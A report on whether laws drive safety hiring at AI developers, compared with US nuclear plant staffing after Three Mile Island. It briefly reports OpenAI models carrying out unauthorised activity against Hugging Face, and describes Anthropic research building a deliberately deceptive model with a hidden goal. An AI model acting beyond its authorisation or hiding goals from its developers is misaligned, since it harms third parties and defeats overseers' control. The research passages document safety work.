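# Whether compliance obligations drive growth in AI developers' safety staff

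## Safety staff at AI developers and the possible causes of their growth

Safety staff are employees of an AI developer whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from its AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employed safety staff for years before any law required it. Since 2025, laws in the European Union and a few US states have begun to require some of this work. In the same period, the companies have grown fast and some have had serious accidents with their systems. Either could also have led them to hire more safety staff, so a larger safety team in 2026 does not prove that the laws caused the growth.

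A compliance obligation is a duty under a law, a regulator's order or a legal settlement, with a penalty for breach. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company chooses to make and can withdraw. The new laws apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers define these companies by computing power and revenue. The largest US developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

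### What safety staff do

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, from July 2023, describes a meeting at which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, presented a plan to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude. The model's public goal would be to give helpful answers, and its hidden goal would be to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether the standard method of training on human feedback would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned him that it might. Hubinger answered that this result would be hard to interpret, because the team might not have tried hard enough to make the deception last. A project like this produces knowledge about training methods but nothing that a company can sell right away.

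Other safety work is more closely tied to the product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a reasonable list of this work. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, and a panel of outside experts grades nine companies for the index. Staff run dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and sometimes run trials that compare how people perform with and without the model. They build filters against misuse and trace malicious users. They monitor models that the company runs internally. Security staff protect the models and the company's computers from theft and intrusion. Policy staff write the safety framework, report incidents to governments and answer regulators.

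There is no agreement on which of these jobs to count as safety jobs. A security engineer at an AI developer does much of the same work as one at a bank, and the developer would need some security engineers even if its models were harmless. A policy specialist may both write incident reports and lobby against bills. Engineers who build misuse filters often belong to a product team and have no safety title. For the same company, a correct count of alignment researchers alone will be several times smaller than a correct count that also includes security, policy and user protection staff.

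### Published counts

The most commonly cited figure comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. In it, Parmy Olson (2026) gave "a rough estimate" and wrote that the people who work on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned online summary of the column, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. That makes a safety share (safety staff divided by all staff) of about 3.4%. These numbers are second-hand, and Mentat notes that neither the counting method nor the definition of a safety role is public.

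Staff numbers also vary widely around the average. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes both figures, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them. The xAI figure, at least, has some independent support. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to June 2026, found no sign of a meaningful safety team there, though xAI did not return its survey.

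An earlier tally, from September 2025, covered the whole field, not just the large developers. Its compiler searched for organisations that work on AI safety, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time workers each had. The tally put about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from estimates of 300 and 100 in 2022. It listed 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus ten in governance at each of the last two. Half a year later, Mentat reports about 200 people at OpenAI, eight times the tally's total of 25. The gap is probably due to the tally's narrower definition rather than to six months of hiring. The tally also has only one staff estimate per organisation, so its growth curve mostly reflects the founding of new organisations and gives little evidence of whether any one developer's team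 has grown.

Newer figures, from the autumn of 2026, cover total staff. IBTimes' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) cites the company's filing for a stock market listing, which gives about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* repeats a press estimate, from the same weeks, of more than 2,500. A safety team of 100 would be 4% of a workforce of 2,500 but under 2% of one of 5,300, so the choice of total can roughly double or halve the safety share even if the definition of safety staff stays the same.

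Job advertisements give evidence about hiring that does not depend on leaks or estimates. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the leading developers' open roles in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the rise came from engineers who help customers use AI, whose share of openings rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's.

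Denain and Hutcheson report no share for safety roles. Some of these roles would fall under research and others under engineering, security or policy, and the published categories do not separate them from other jobs. The two analysts also warn that an advertisement describes a job a company wants to fill, not the staff it has, and that a single listing may lead to ten hires or to none. The data do show that commercial hiring was outpacing all other hiring in early 2026. When a company hires in this pattern, its safety team can grow even as the safety share falls.

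Published research has also been used as a proxy for safety staffing. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work concerned safety. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out flaws in the method. The count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which are on a separate site. Developers also keep most of their work on making models more capable private, so their published research leans towards safety by an amount outsiders can't measure. Finke had called the link between his measure and what it was meant to indicate dubious from the start, and the Anthropic trend in particular is weak evidence about staff.

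### Compliance work, substantive safety work and the baseline

Even a good count of safety staff would not show what work they do. Compliance work is work that staff do to meet a compliance obligation or to prove that they have met it. Substantive safety work makes harm less likely by changing the AI system, its use or the company's decisions. In a restaurant, a cook who logs the fridge temperatures for the health inspector is doing compliance work. A cook who notices that the fridge door no longer seals and has it repaired is doing substantive safety work, even if no inspector ever visits.

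Much work is both compliance work and safety work, and this report calls it joint work. For example, a health code requires a restaurant to check food temperatures every morning, and if the chicken is too warm, the cook throws it away. The baseline is the staff a company would have employed without the obligation. A restaurant in a town with no health code would still pay someone to scrub the pans, because customers who fall ill do not come back. Only staff beyond that baseline are employed because of the code.

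Whether testing at an AI developer is joint work or only compliance work depends on what happens after the test. Suppose a law requires a developer to check whether a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The testers do joint work if a bad result can delay the release, but only compliance work if the release goes ahead whatever they find. Their job titles are the same in both cases. The Future of Life Institute reports something close to the second case at xAI, where no procedure ties a breached threshold to a decision about release. It also found that five US developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

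Anthropic is a rare example of a company that has partly documented the distinction, with a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its voluntary safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose complaints appear in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the compliance framework weaker and says it contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally. If his reading is right, the staff who carry out the stricter internal checks are doing work that Anthropic could stop without breaching that framework, so they belong to the baseline.

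### Four explanations of growth

Legal duties may lead developers to hire safety staff, because a law can require tests, documents, incident reports or audits, and somebody has to do that work. The many new and revised safety frameworks published before the deadlines fit this explanation, but a company can revise a document with the people it already has. xAI published a framework, yet the institute's reviewers could not find a real safety team at the company.

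**Operational need** covers the work a company must do to keep its product running, sellable and free of costly failures, whatever the law says. In July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out unauthorised activity against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. California's attorney general sued over the incident only months afterwards, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the move, although OpenAI's managers may well have expected legal trouble. The engineers already worked at OpenAI, so a count of security staff would have jumped that month without any hiring.

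A developer that adds offices, products and customers hires more people of every kind, including safety staff. *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (Financial Express, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff at around 40 in April 2022. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that the company later grew from 85 to 300 within a year, and the listing documents give a later figure of 5,300. A safety team that kept its share of the workforce would have grown more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Any claim that a law enlarged Anthropic's safety staff must first subtract the growth explained by the company's expansion.

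Developers may also hire safety staff by choice, because their leaders believe the danger is real, because good researchers prefer to work for a careful company, or because a reputation for care is worth money. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave the first reason in June 2026, when she said that its founders had started the company to build AI in an "ethical, responsible, fair" way (Observer, *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Charts Leaner A.I. Strategy*, 2026). Founders have a financial reason to say such things shortly before a share sale, but Anthropic also seems to look for this belief when hiring. Free Press Journal, citing Axios, reports that its interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its ambitions for the sake of safety and its shares fell to zero. On recruitment, the podcaster Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*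 that developers fear their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave.

People have publicly disputed whether the reputation is sincere since at least October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and his colleagues meant what they said. For staffing, the motive matters mainly because it affects how long a team lasts. A team that exists to impress customers or recruits is at risk once they stop paying attention. A team that exists out of conviction may last longer, but conviction can also weaken as a company changes. By late November 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, was describing a trillion-dollar business at odds with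 the safety movement that had helped to create it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. This requirement is better classed as a choice than as a compliance obligation, because the founders chose to take it on and it does not specify how many testers to hire.

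The four causes would leave different traces in hiring records.

| Main cause | When hiring happens | Which roles grow | What follows if the pressure ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Around a law's passage, its deadlines and its enforcement; mostly at companies the law covers | The work the law names: required tests, documentation, incident reports, audit support, legal review | After repeal or lax enforcement, companies cut the jobs or move the people elsewhere |
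| Operational need | After accidents, before risky launches, when large customers ask questions | Security, monitoring, misuse prevention | Staff stay as long as the product is on sale and the problem persists |
| Company growth | In step with total headcount | All roles at about the same rate, with a steady safety share | A hiring freeze or layoffs hit safety staff along with everyone else |
| Choice | Before any law or accident; after a change of leaders or a burst of public attention | Research with no near-term use in a product, plus visible senior posts | A team can shrink or disappear while the law and the product stay the same |

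Timing is the easiest of these to observe but also the easiest to misread. A careful company may hire a year or more before a deadline, which can make hiring for compliance look voluntary. Lawmakers also tend to write into law what the better companies already do, so the staff who satisfy a duty may have been hired before it existed. After an accident, companies hire engineers at once and regulators act a little later, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes explains growth in those months. Roles help somewhat, since it is hard to attribute a new specialist in regulatory reporting to a company's convictions, or Hubinger's work on a deceptive model to any statute, but dangerous-capability testers fit nearly every row of the table.

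The last column separates the causes best because it shows who stays when one pressure ends and the others remain. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 could have provided such a test. As Wiblin reads it, the bill would have barred US states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. If Congress had passed it, the state duties would have ended while the products, customers and founders' beliefs stayed the same. The result would still have been hard to interpret, because the draft replaced the state rules with federal ones, and a company might have kept the same people to comply with those.

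## US nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had a serious accident after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. No one died or was injured. Over the next decade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, issued hundreds of new rules, guides and notices. According to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, no other single event has changed nuclear regulation as much. By the early 1990s a typical plant probably employed nearly four times as many people as in the late 1970s.

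Company growth, one of the four explanations for larger safety teams, can mostly be ruled out at nuclear plants, which makes them easier to study than AI developers in this respect. A plant's generating capacity hardly changes once it is running, even if its staff quadruples. The comparison has two weaknesses. Nuclear staff counts include everyone at the plant, from guards to accountants, and nobody has published a separate count of safety staff. State commissions also let most plant owners recover their running costs through electricity prices, so an extra employee cost the owner less than an extra tester costs an AI developer.

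### How much staffing grew

The usual staffing figures come from the consulting firm Navigant. *Manning Madness*, Devanney's blog post against what he sees as gross overstaffing, quotes them from a 2013 publication by the firm. The median plant had 241 staff in 1975–79, 426 in 1980–84 and 913 in 1990–95. Devanney gives no figure for 1985–89 and does not say whether Navigant counted contractors, or whether a site with two reactors counts as one plant or two.

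Part of the rise may come from a change in the set of plants. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Operating Costs* (1995), by the US Department of Energy's statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration, covers 47 plants up to the mid-1980s and 69 after that. Reactors that opened in the early 1970s typically had a capacity of 500 to 700 megawatts, and those that opened in the mid-1980s had over 1,200. Larger plants probably need more people, which would raise the median even if the older plants hired nobody. But operating costs, which are mostly wages, followed a similar path at the plants that were already running in 1983, so the newer plants probably don't explain the whole rise. Devanney also reports that Yankee Rowe, a small plant that opened in 1960 with 65 staff, had 265 when it closed in 1992, though he does not say how much of that growth came before 1979.

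*Benchmarking Nuclear Plant Staffing*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, contradicts the Navigant figures. Robert Peltier, the magazine's editor, writes in it that average staffing peaked in the 1970s and 1980s at 1,500 workers or more per reactor. If he is right, plants were already heavily staffed before the accident and there was no fourfold rise. His detailed data, from an industry benchmarking group, start in 2004, and he gives no separate source for the earlier peak.

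Operating costs make his figure hard to believe for the 1970s. In 1974–76 the average plant spent about $25 a year, in 1993 dollars, on operation and maintenance for each kilowatt of capacity. A 1,000-megawatt plant, large for the time, would have spent $25 million, about $17 million of it on labour. That is roughly $11,000 per worker for a staff of 1,500, far too little for skilled technicians, compared with about $70,000 for a staff of 241. The reported costs leave out some benefits and payroll taxes, but not enough to explain the difference. POWER's number may include construction crews and temporary workers hired for refuelling. Navigant's medians fit the cost records much better, so the rest of this section relies on them.

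### Three pressures on the plants

After the accident, plants came under pressure from NRC rules, an industry body's standards, and the lesson that badly trained operators could wreck a reactor. NRC rules are compliance obligations, while training operators well enough to prevent an accident is an operational need. The industry body's standards are harder to classify.

Before 1980, the NRC's major changes mainly affected how companies designed and built plants. According to the Energy Information Administration, many new requirements in the 1980s affected how many people a plant needed to run. The main requirements that followed Three Mile Island concerned operator training. The NRC added more as it learned from other incidents. In 1985, the Davis-Besse plant lost all its feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor system. Afterwards, the NRC changed how it assessed operators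 and carried out more inspections. It also began to score plants on their safety performance, which put indirect pressure on owners to spend more.

The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response to the accident, to give plants information and research support that would improve their safety and performance. Navigant, in the passage that Devanney quotes, attributes the growth in staff both to new requirements from the NRC and to those the industry imposed on itself through INPO. INPO's standards are formally voluntary, but some observers have argued that the NRC handed part of its regulatory job to INPO. The Energy Information Administration's analysts could not test this because INPO does not publish the information it gives to plants. They concluded that if INPO did act as a second regulator, nobody could measure the result.

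Plants had a training problem regardless of what the law required. Inquiries by the NRC and Congress found that operators at Three Mile Island and across the industry had not had enough training to handle accidents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*. At Three Mile Island, operators' mistakes made the accident worse. Better training required instructors, as well as extra operators to cover shifts while their colleagues trained. In February 1984 NRC staff drew up a plan for binding rules on training and qualifications, as Congress had required, and the industry opposed it. That opposition does not prove that companies would have trained fewer people without a rule, since they may have wanted to run the training themselves. A plant could therefore have hired an instructor in 1985 because of the NRC, because of INPO, or because its owner had read about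 the accident.

Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, the median plant added 672 people. Only 185 of them had been added by 1980–84, so almost three-quarters of the growth came later. Most formal changes to the NRC's regulations came in the late 1970s and early 1980s. For the rest of the 1980s, the steady growth was in bulletins, letters and notices, which did not legally oblige owners to act, although most followed the suggestions. The early rules may still explain some of the later hiring, because plants can take years to hire and train people for a new rule, but the largest rise in staff came when much of the NRC's new output was advice.

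### Rules that name the post

Most NRC requirements describe a task and leave the owner to decide how many people should do it. An exception is a regulation the NRC added in the early 1980s, which sets the minimum number of licensed reactor operators and senior reactor operators on shift. It does not cover unlicensed staff, such as the workers who operate valves and pumps around the plant.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to find out whether the legal minimum for staffing was enough. According to the NRC's *Issue 175*, which summarises the work, researchers surveyed seven plants and worked through accident scenarios that would stretch a shift crew. Every plant's written requirements set the number of licensed operators at the legal minimum, though typical staffing was higher. Plants also gave staff emergency tasks that no regulation required,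 and they differed widely in how many licensed and unlicensed staff their procedures required. None had used a systematic method to work out how many staff it needed.

The rule therefore set the staffing number on paper but not how many people usually came to work. Owners have a good reason to write down only the minimum, since the NRC can enforce whatever they commit to in a plant's licence documents. The extra people on shift belong to the baseline, although other NRC requirements may have created some of their work. Seven plants are a small sample, and the summary does not give the size of the surplus. It mentions that the owners were trying to cut costs and might reduce the extra staff.

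The rule could not have produced much of the fourfold growth. The Energy Information Administration's analysts wrote that most plants had no more than 40 to 50 operators in a workforce of about 1,000. (Elsewhere they put operators at 16% of staff, a figure that may include people who work outside the control room.) Even if every operator was hired to meet the minimum, the rule would account for only a small part of the 672 added posts.

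A rule can also require a role without adding staff. After the accident, plants had to provide a shift technical advisor, who gives engineering advice when something goes wrong. In 1986 the NRC encouraged owners to combine this role with that of a senior operator, so one employee could meet both requirements. Of the 79 sites that kept a dedicated advisor, 20 had the advisor on call. Some plants also made the advisor lead the fire brigade or handle communications during an emergency, and NRC staff worried that this would distract the advisor from the accident. An AI developer could likewise meet a legal requirement for a named safety officer by giving the title to someone who already has another job.

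Non-binding advice sometimes had more effect. In 1991 the NRC issued a notice about incidents in which crews had too few people for their duties. The industry then surveyed its 113 members, and 110 replied. About 93% of them had reviewed their staffing after the notice, and the rest had done so shortly before. Some hired more people, some reassigned duties and some changed equipment to reduce operators' workload. The survey is weak evidence on whether the plants were safe, because the industry ran it and every respondent judged its own staffing adequate. It is better evidence that a warning can lead to hiring without a new obligation.

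Brookhaven's *Technical basis for staffing levels at nuclear power plants* says the NRC was concerned because staffing problems had occurred at plants that met the minimum. But the agency decided it lacked grounds for a general rule. It closed the issue in 1996 without new requirements and dealt with individual plants when problems arose.

Security guards are a clearer case of hiring because of a rule. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC ordered plants to strengthen their security. Plants must also defend themselves in mock attacks, so the number of guards they need depends largely on the attacking force they must repel. Devanney reports that California's Diablo Canyon plant had about 100 armed and 200 unarmed guards in 2000, and that this guard force doubled after the 2001 attacks. He adds that a mock attack can involve up to 12 attackers and occupy 80 to 90 plant staff.

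His Diablo Canyon figures should be read with caution. If both groups of guards doubled, the plant would have had about 600 guards, more than two-fifths of the 1,400-person payroll he gives for the site. Plants also had many guards before 2001. A 1987 study put security workers at about 17% of on-site staff at a typical large plant. The attacks alone might have persuaded owners to hire more guards, but the orders are the more likely cause because owners were shrinking other departments at the time.

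### Operating costs as a measure of staff

The most careful attempt to explain the growth uses operation and maintenance costs as a proxy for staff numbers. Utilities reported these costs to the federal government every year in a standard form, but no comparable public record of staff exists for the whole period. Labour made up about 67% of these costs according to the main text of the Energy Information Administration's 1995 study, and about 75% according to its appendix. The rest went on materials and supplies. About 47% of plant staff did maintenance and support work.

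Adjusted for inflation, these costs rose from about $22 per kilowatt of capacity in 1974 to about $97 in 1992. They grew about 11% a year until 1987 and less than 1% a year after that. The total increase, more than fourfold, is close to the growth in Navigant's medians, though the periods do not match exactly.

Costs can rise because a plant employs more people or because it pays them more. The analysts controlled for wage rates and the price of materials, so the remaining changes in cost reflect changes in the amount of labour and materials used. But the wage figures left out overtime, so longer hours for the same workers could look like extra staff.

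Changes in bookkeeping may also explain some of the apparent growth in staff. Owners had some freedom to record a repair as either a running cost or an investment, and they may have had a growing incentive to choose the first because they recovered running costs at once. Reported costs also left out items such as accident insurance, NRC fees, pensions and health insurance, and may have understated true operating costs by up to 30%.

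### The model and its results

The analysts used 854 yearly observations from 69 plants, covering 1975 to 1992. A simplified version of their equation is:

cost(i,t) = a(i) + b × R(t) + c × P(i,t) + d × A(i,t) + other terms

In this equation, i is a plant and t is a year. The constant a(i) accounts for anything permanent about a plant, such as its design, so the analysis explains only why costs at the same plant changed over time. R(t) is the running total of NRC actions (changes to the regulations, guides, bulletins and letters). P(i,t) is the price of replacement power, and A(i,t) is the plant's age. The other terms include wages, the prices of fuel and materials, NRC fines, state regulation and the previous year's costs.

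Replacement power is the electricity a utility must get elsewhere when its reactor is shut. From 1974 to 1993, a typical plant was out of service for about 100 days a year, at a cost of roughly $25 million. When replacement power became more expensive, each lost day cost the owner more, which gave it a stronger reason to pay for maintenance. Analysts can therefore use the cost of replacement power to measure operational need.

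Between 1975 and 1987, NRC activity and what plants learned from their growing experience with reactors together raised annual operating costs by about $9.10 per kilowatt each year. Higher replacement power prices added about $3.10 per kilowatt each year. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, the $9.10 increase raised annual costs by a further $9.1 million each year. If two-thirds of that paid for labour, annual staffing costs grew by about $6 million each year.

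The two increases add up to $12.20, but actual costs rose by only $5.06 a year. Other factors in the model, including higher prices for labour, materials and equipment, reduced the amount of work that owners paid for and offset the remaining $7 or so. Each estimate is of how much costs would have changed if only that factor had moved and the rest had stayed at their 1975 levels. Over 12 years, $9.10 a year adds up to about $109 per kilowatt, which is more than the average plant's entire operating cost in 1985–89 (about $87). The $9.10 therefore doesn't show what share of a plant's staff worked on compliance.

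A 1% increase in the running total of NRC actions was associated with a rise of about 0.5% in costs. A 1% increase in a plant's average fines raised its costs by only about 0.03%, perhaps because most fines were below $100,000. The analysts thought bad publicity might worry owners more than the fines did.

State regulation also affected costs, although its aim was cheap and reliable electricity. A strict state commission might refuse to let an owner charge customers for replacement power, which gave the owner another reason to spend on maintenance. Some states rewarded plants that ran well and penalised those that ran badly. Plants in those states each cost about $5 million a year more to operate than otherwise identical plants elsewhere. Critics attribute maintenance workers to the burden of safety regulation, but some of those workers may have been employed to keep the turbines running.

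After 1987 replacement power became cheaper, which lowered operating costs by about $3.40 per kilowatt each year, and total cost growth fell to $2.40. The combined effect of NRC activity and learning was larger than before, so the slowdown came mainly from weaker economic incentives. The NRC had tried to make its regulation cheaper in the same years, and in 1988 it introduced limits on required changes to existing plants. The analysts found no sign that a typical NRC action had become less costly, though they noted that costs might have been even higher without these efforts.

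### Why the analysts could not isolate regulation

In the equation, R(t) is the total number of NRC actions by a given year and is the same for every plant, so there was no group of plants without the new rules to compare with the rest. The total could only go up, and it did so at a nearly constant pace, passing 300 in 1979 and 1,100 by the early 1990s. Because R(t) was close to a steady time trend, its effect on costs would be hard to separate from that of any other cause that grew steadily over the same years, such as INPO's influence, a change in management or better knowledge of what could go wrong in a reactor.

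Industry experience shows the difficulty most clearly. Let L(t) be the total number of years that all US reactors had operated, and let g be its effect on costs. If experience grows in proportion to NRC actions, then L(t) = k × R(t), where k is a constant, and the two effects combine:

b × R(t) + g × L(t) = (b + g × k) × R(t)

The data can be used to estimate the sum in the brackets but not its parts. The $9.10 might be about $12 from new rules minus $3 that plants saved through experience. It could equally be about $7 from rules plus $2 from experience, if plants that understood their reactors better found more to inspect and repair. The analysts considered both possibilities and could not tell which was correct.

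When the analysts replaced the count of NRC actions with years of industry experience, a 1% increase in experience was associated with a rise of about 0.3% in costs. When they used a separate term for each year instead, the unexplained cost of running a plant grew by $4 million to $5 million a year during the 1980s. All three measures captured much the same upward trend. The analysts also tried assuming that the effect of regulation grew exponentially. In that version, regulation had no significant effect and the ageing of plants had a large one, but they rejected the result because exponential growth did not fit the yearly pattern of costs.

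They also applied the same method to large repairs and required changes to plants, which utilities recorded as investments. For this spending, NRC activity and learning together reduced costs by about $2.60 per kilowatt each year between 1975 and 1992. More rules are unlikely to have made the work cheaper, particularly since case studies had attributed about half of such spending to regulation. Plants probably learned to do the work at lower cost and saved more than the new rules added. If learning can completely hide the effect of regulation in one set of accounts, it can distort the estimate in another.

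A similar study of AI developers would face the same problem, because the cumulative number of AI laws would rise along with model capability, company revenue and experience of accidents. A regression could easily attribute growth in safety staff to the laws when these other factors caused it. One possible advantage of studying AI developers is that those too small for the laws to cover could serve as an imperfect comparison group. For nuclear plants, the analysts recommended detailed histories of individual sites that would trace each increase in costs to its cause.

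### What changed between the three editions

The 1995 study was the third in a series, and the statements about regulation in the first two editions sound more certain. Those editions were the Energy Information Administration's *An analysis of nuclear power plant operating costs* (1988) and *An Analysis of Nuclear Plant Operating Costs* (1991).

| Edition | Years of cost data | Growth in operation and maintenance costs, after inflation | Measure of regulation | Conclusion about regulation |
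|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1974–84 | 12% a year | The passage of time | Main cause of the rise, partly offset by learning |
| 1991 | 1974–89 | Under 5% a year from 1984 to 1989 | The passage of time | Main cause of the rise, partly offset by learning |
| 1995 | 1974–93 | About 11% a year to 1987, under 1% after that | Running total of NRC actions, checked against time | Largest cause when combined with learning; impossible to separate from it |

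In the first two editions, the analysts controlled for everything they could measure and attributed the remaining upward trend to regulation. Their finding that regulation was the main cause depended on how they labeled this unexplained trend. In 1995 they improved the analysis by adding a count of actual NRC actions. But the count correlated so closely with time that the result hardly changed, and the analysts described it more cautiously as a joint effect.

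The first two editions also reported that operating costs fell as a plant grew older. This effect disappeared in the 1995 edition, which had about 50% more observations than the first and used regional prices for materials. The analysts suspected that the earlier result had come from the years they had studied and the way they had built the model. The last edition supports a weaker claim that regulation drove staffing, so it is the better one to cite on that question.

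### The dispute over whether plants needed the staff

Devanney thinks most of the added posts were useless. He argues that the basic work of a nuclear plant has not changed since 1960 while automation has improved enormously, so staff numbers should have fallen. Gas plants run with a few people on shift, and some have nobody on site. He thinks a nuclear plant needs about ten people per shift and perhaps 20 day workers, with travelling teams for refuelling. He says a typical single-reactor US plant has close to 1,000 people on its payroll.

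His best evidence comes from Spain. Three reactors near Barcelona normally employ 850 people, or about 283 each. When the Covid pandemic began, the plants sent non-essential staff home and ran with 120, or 40 per reactor. The pandemic figure does not show how few people can maintain a reactor for 40 years, because a plant can put off inspections, training and repairs for some months without visible harm. The normal figure is the greater challenge to US practice, provided that it counts contractors as US payrolls do.

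Devanney is less convincing about what the other employees do. He quotes a long list of job categories from the International Atomic Energy Agency, including chemistry, document control, fire protection and quality assurance, and says he finds it impossible to work out what these people are for. He notes that as many as 200 people at a site may have jobs in "work control" and is "pretty sure it's not real work", but he does not examine the jobs. Work control could be paperwork for inspectors, or it could stop two crews from taking the same safety system apart on the same day.

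The inquiries after Three Mile Island found that operators across the industry lacked the training to deal with an accident, so staffing before 1979 is a poor standard for how many people a plant needs. An argument based on the small crews of the early plants works only if those crews were adequate, and the accident is strong evidence that some were not. The added training served safety as well as compliance, since it reduced a danger that had already damaged a reactor.

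The inquiries' finding of poor control-room training cannot justify the hundreds of posts added in maintenance, security and administration, because operators and their instructors were only a small part of a plant's workforce. Those posts may still have done some good. Between 1983 and 1990 the average US plant's output rose from about 54% to 70% of what it could have produced at full power, though the Energy Information Administration's analysts did not know how much of the increase came from higher maintenance spending. Owners soon had reason to find out how many of the posts they could cut, and by the late 1990s Nuclear Engineering International expected staff numbers to keep falling by about 3% a year.

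## Staff cuts at US nuclear plants after 1993

US nuclear plants began cutting staff in 1993, while the federal safety rules that followed Three Mile Island stayed largely in force. The cuts are some evidence of why plants had employed so many people. Owners could lawfully cut posts they had created while electricity customers were paying for them, but not posts that the rules required.

### How far staffing fell

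Tim D. Martin & Associates, a consultancy that compares staffing between plants, published figures up to 1998 in Nuclear Engineering International. Staff numbers fell by 3–4% a year, or 14–18% over five years. At Navigant's median plant of 913 people, that would remove about 130 to 170 posts, a fifth to a quarter of the 672 that the typical plant had added since the late 1970s. Output rose and safety indicators improved over the same period.

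Maintenance lost the most jobs, and the plants with the most staff made the deepest recent cuts. Most owners cut staff by not replacing people who left. About half of maintenance groups went down to two shifts. Contractors levelled off at about 10% of staff, so they probably did not take over most of the lost jobs.

Even the leanest plants still had far more staff than plants in the 1970s. In 1998 the best performers, which the consultancy chose for their costs, output and NRC ratings, had about 800 people at a site with one reactor and 1,200 at a site with two. The median plant in 1975–79 had 241 people, although reactors were smaller then. Economic pressure therefore reversed only a modest part of the growth.

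Later figures are harder to reconcile. POWER reported that average staffing had fallen by a third or more since 2000, but its data show a change of less than 1% between 2004 and 2008. Nearly all of the fall would have to have happened in about four years, at almost 10% a year, which seems too fast. World Nuclear News' *Staffing levels steady at US plants* describes a Goodnight Consulting survey that found almost no change over a year. Single-reactor plants averaged 0.94 staff per megawatt, or about 940 people for 1,000 megawatts. That is no lower than Navigant's median for the early 1990s, perhaps because Goodnight also counted head-office support and long-term contractors.

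### Economic pressure and safety rules in the 1990s

By the late 1990s at least 17 states had passed laws to open their electricity markets to competition. Plant owners in competitive markets could no longer count on customers to cover their costs, and expensive plants risked closure. The consultancy attributed the permanent shutdown of three plants (Zion, Maine Yankee and Connecticut Yankee) to their costs.

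Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because staffing began to fall in 1993 and no owner sold a reactor to an independent power company until 1999. Some owners may have cut staff early to prepare for competition. Others already had a reason to save money or produce more electricity from their reactors. A preliminary draft of *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) notes that by the end of 1990 sixteen states had tied some of the income from 60 reactors to performance. In 1988, for example, California began paying the owner of Diablo Canyon a fixed price for every unit of electricity the plant produced.

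The NRC's approach changed more slowly than the market. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) traces its history for the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a nonprofit that promotes new energy technology. In 1994 several utilities hired the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess the agency, and the firm concluded that the official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. The utilities wanted lighter inspection, so the finding needs some caution, but a 1995 audit by the NRC's inspector general supported part of it. If Towers Perrin was right, some plant staff were doing work that inspectors wanted but no rule required.

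The NRC formally encouraged the use of numerical risk estimates in 1995, which pointed towards more flexible regulation. But controversy over safety at the Millstone plant in Connecticut then pushed the agency towards strictly enforcing every requirement, including those that mattered little for safety. The larger change came after a Senate hearing in July 1998, when Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third. In 2000 the NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process, which grades problems by their importance for safety and bases the agency's response on that grade.

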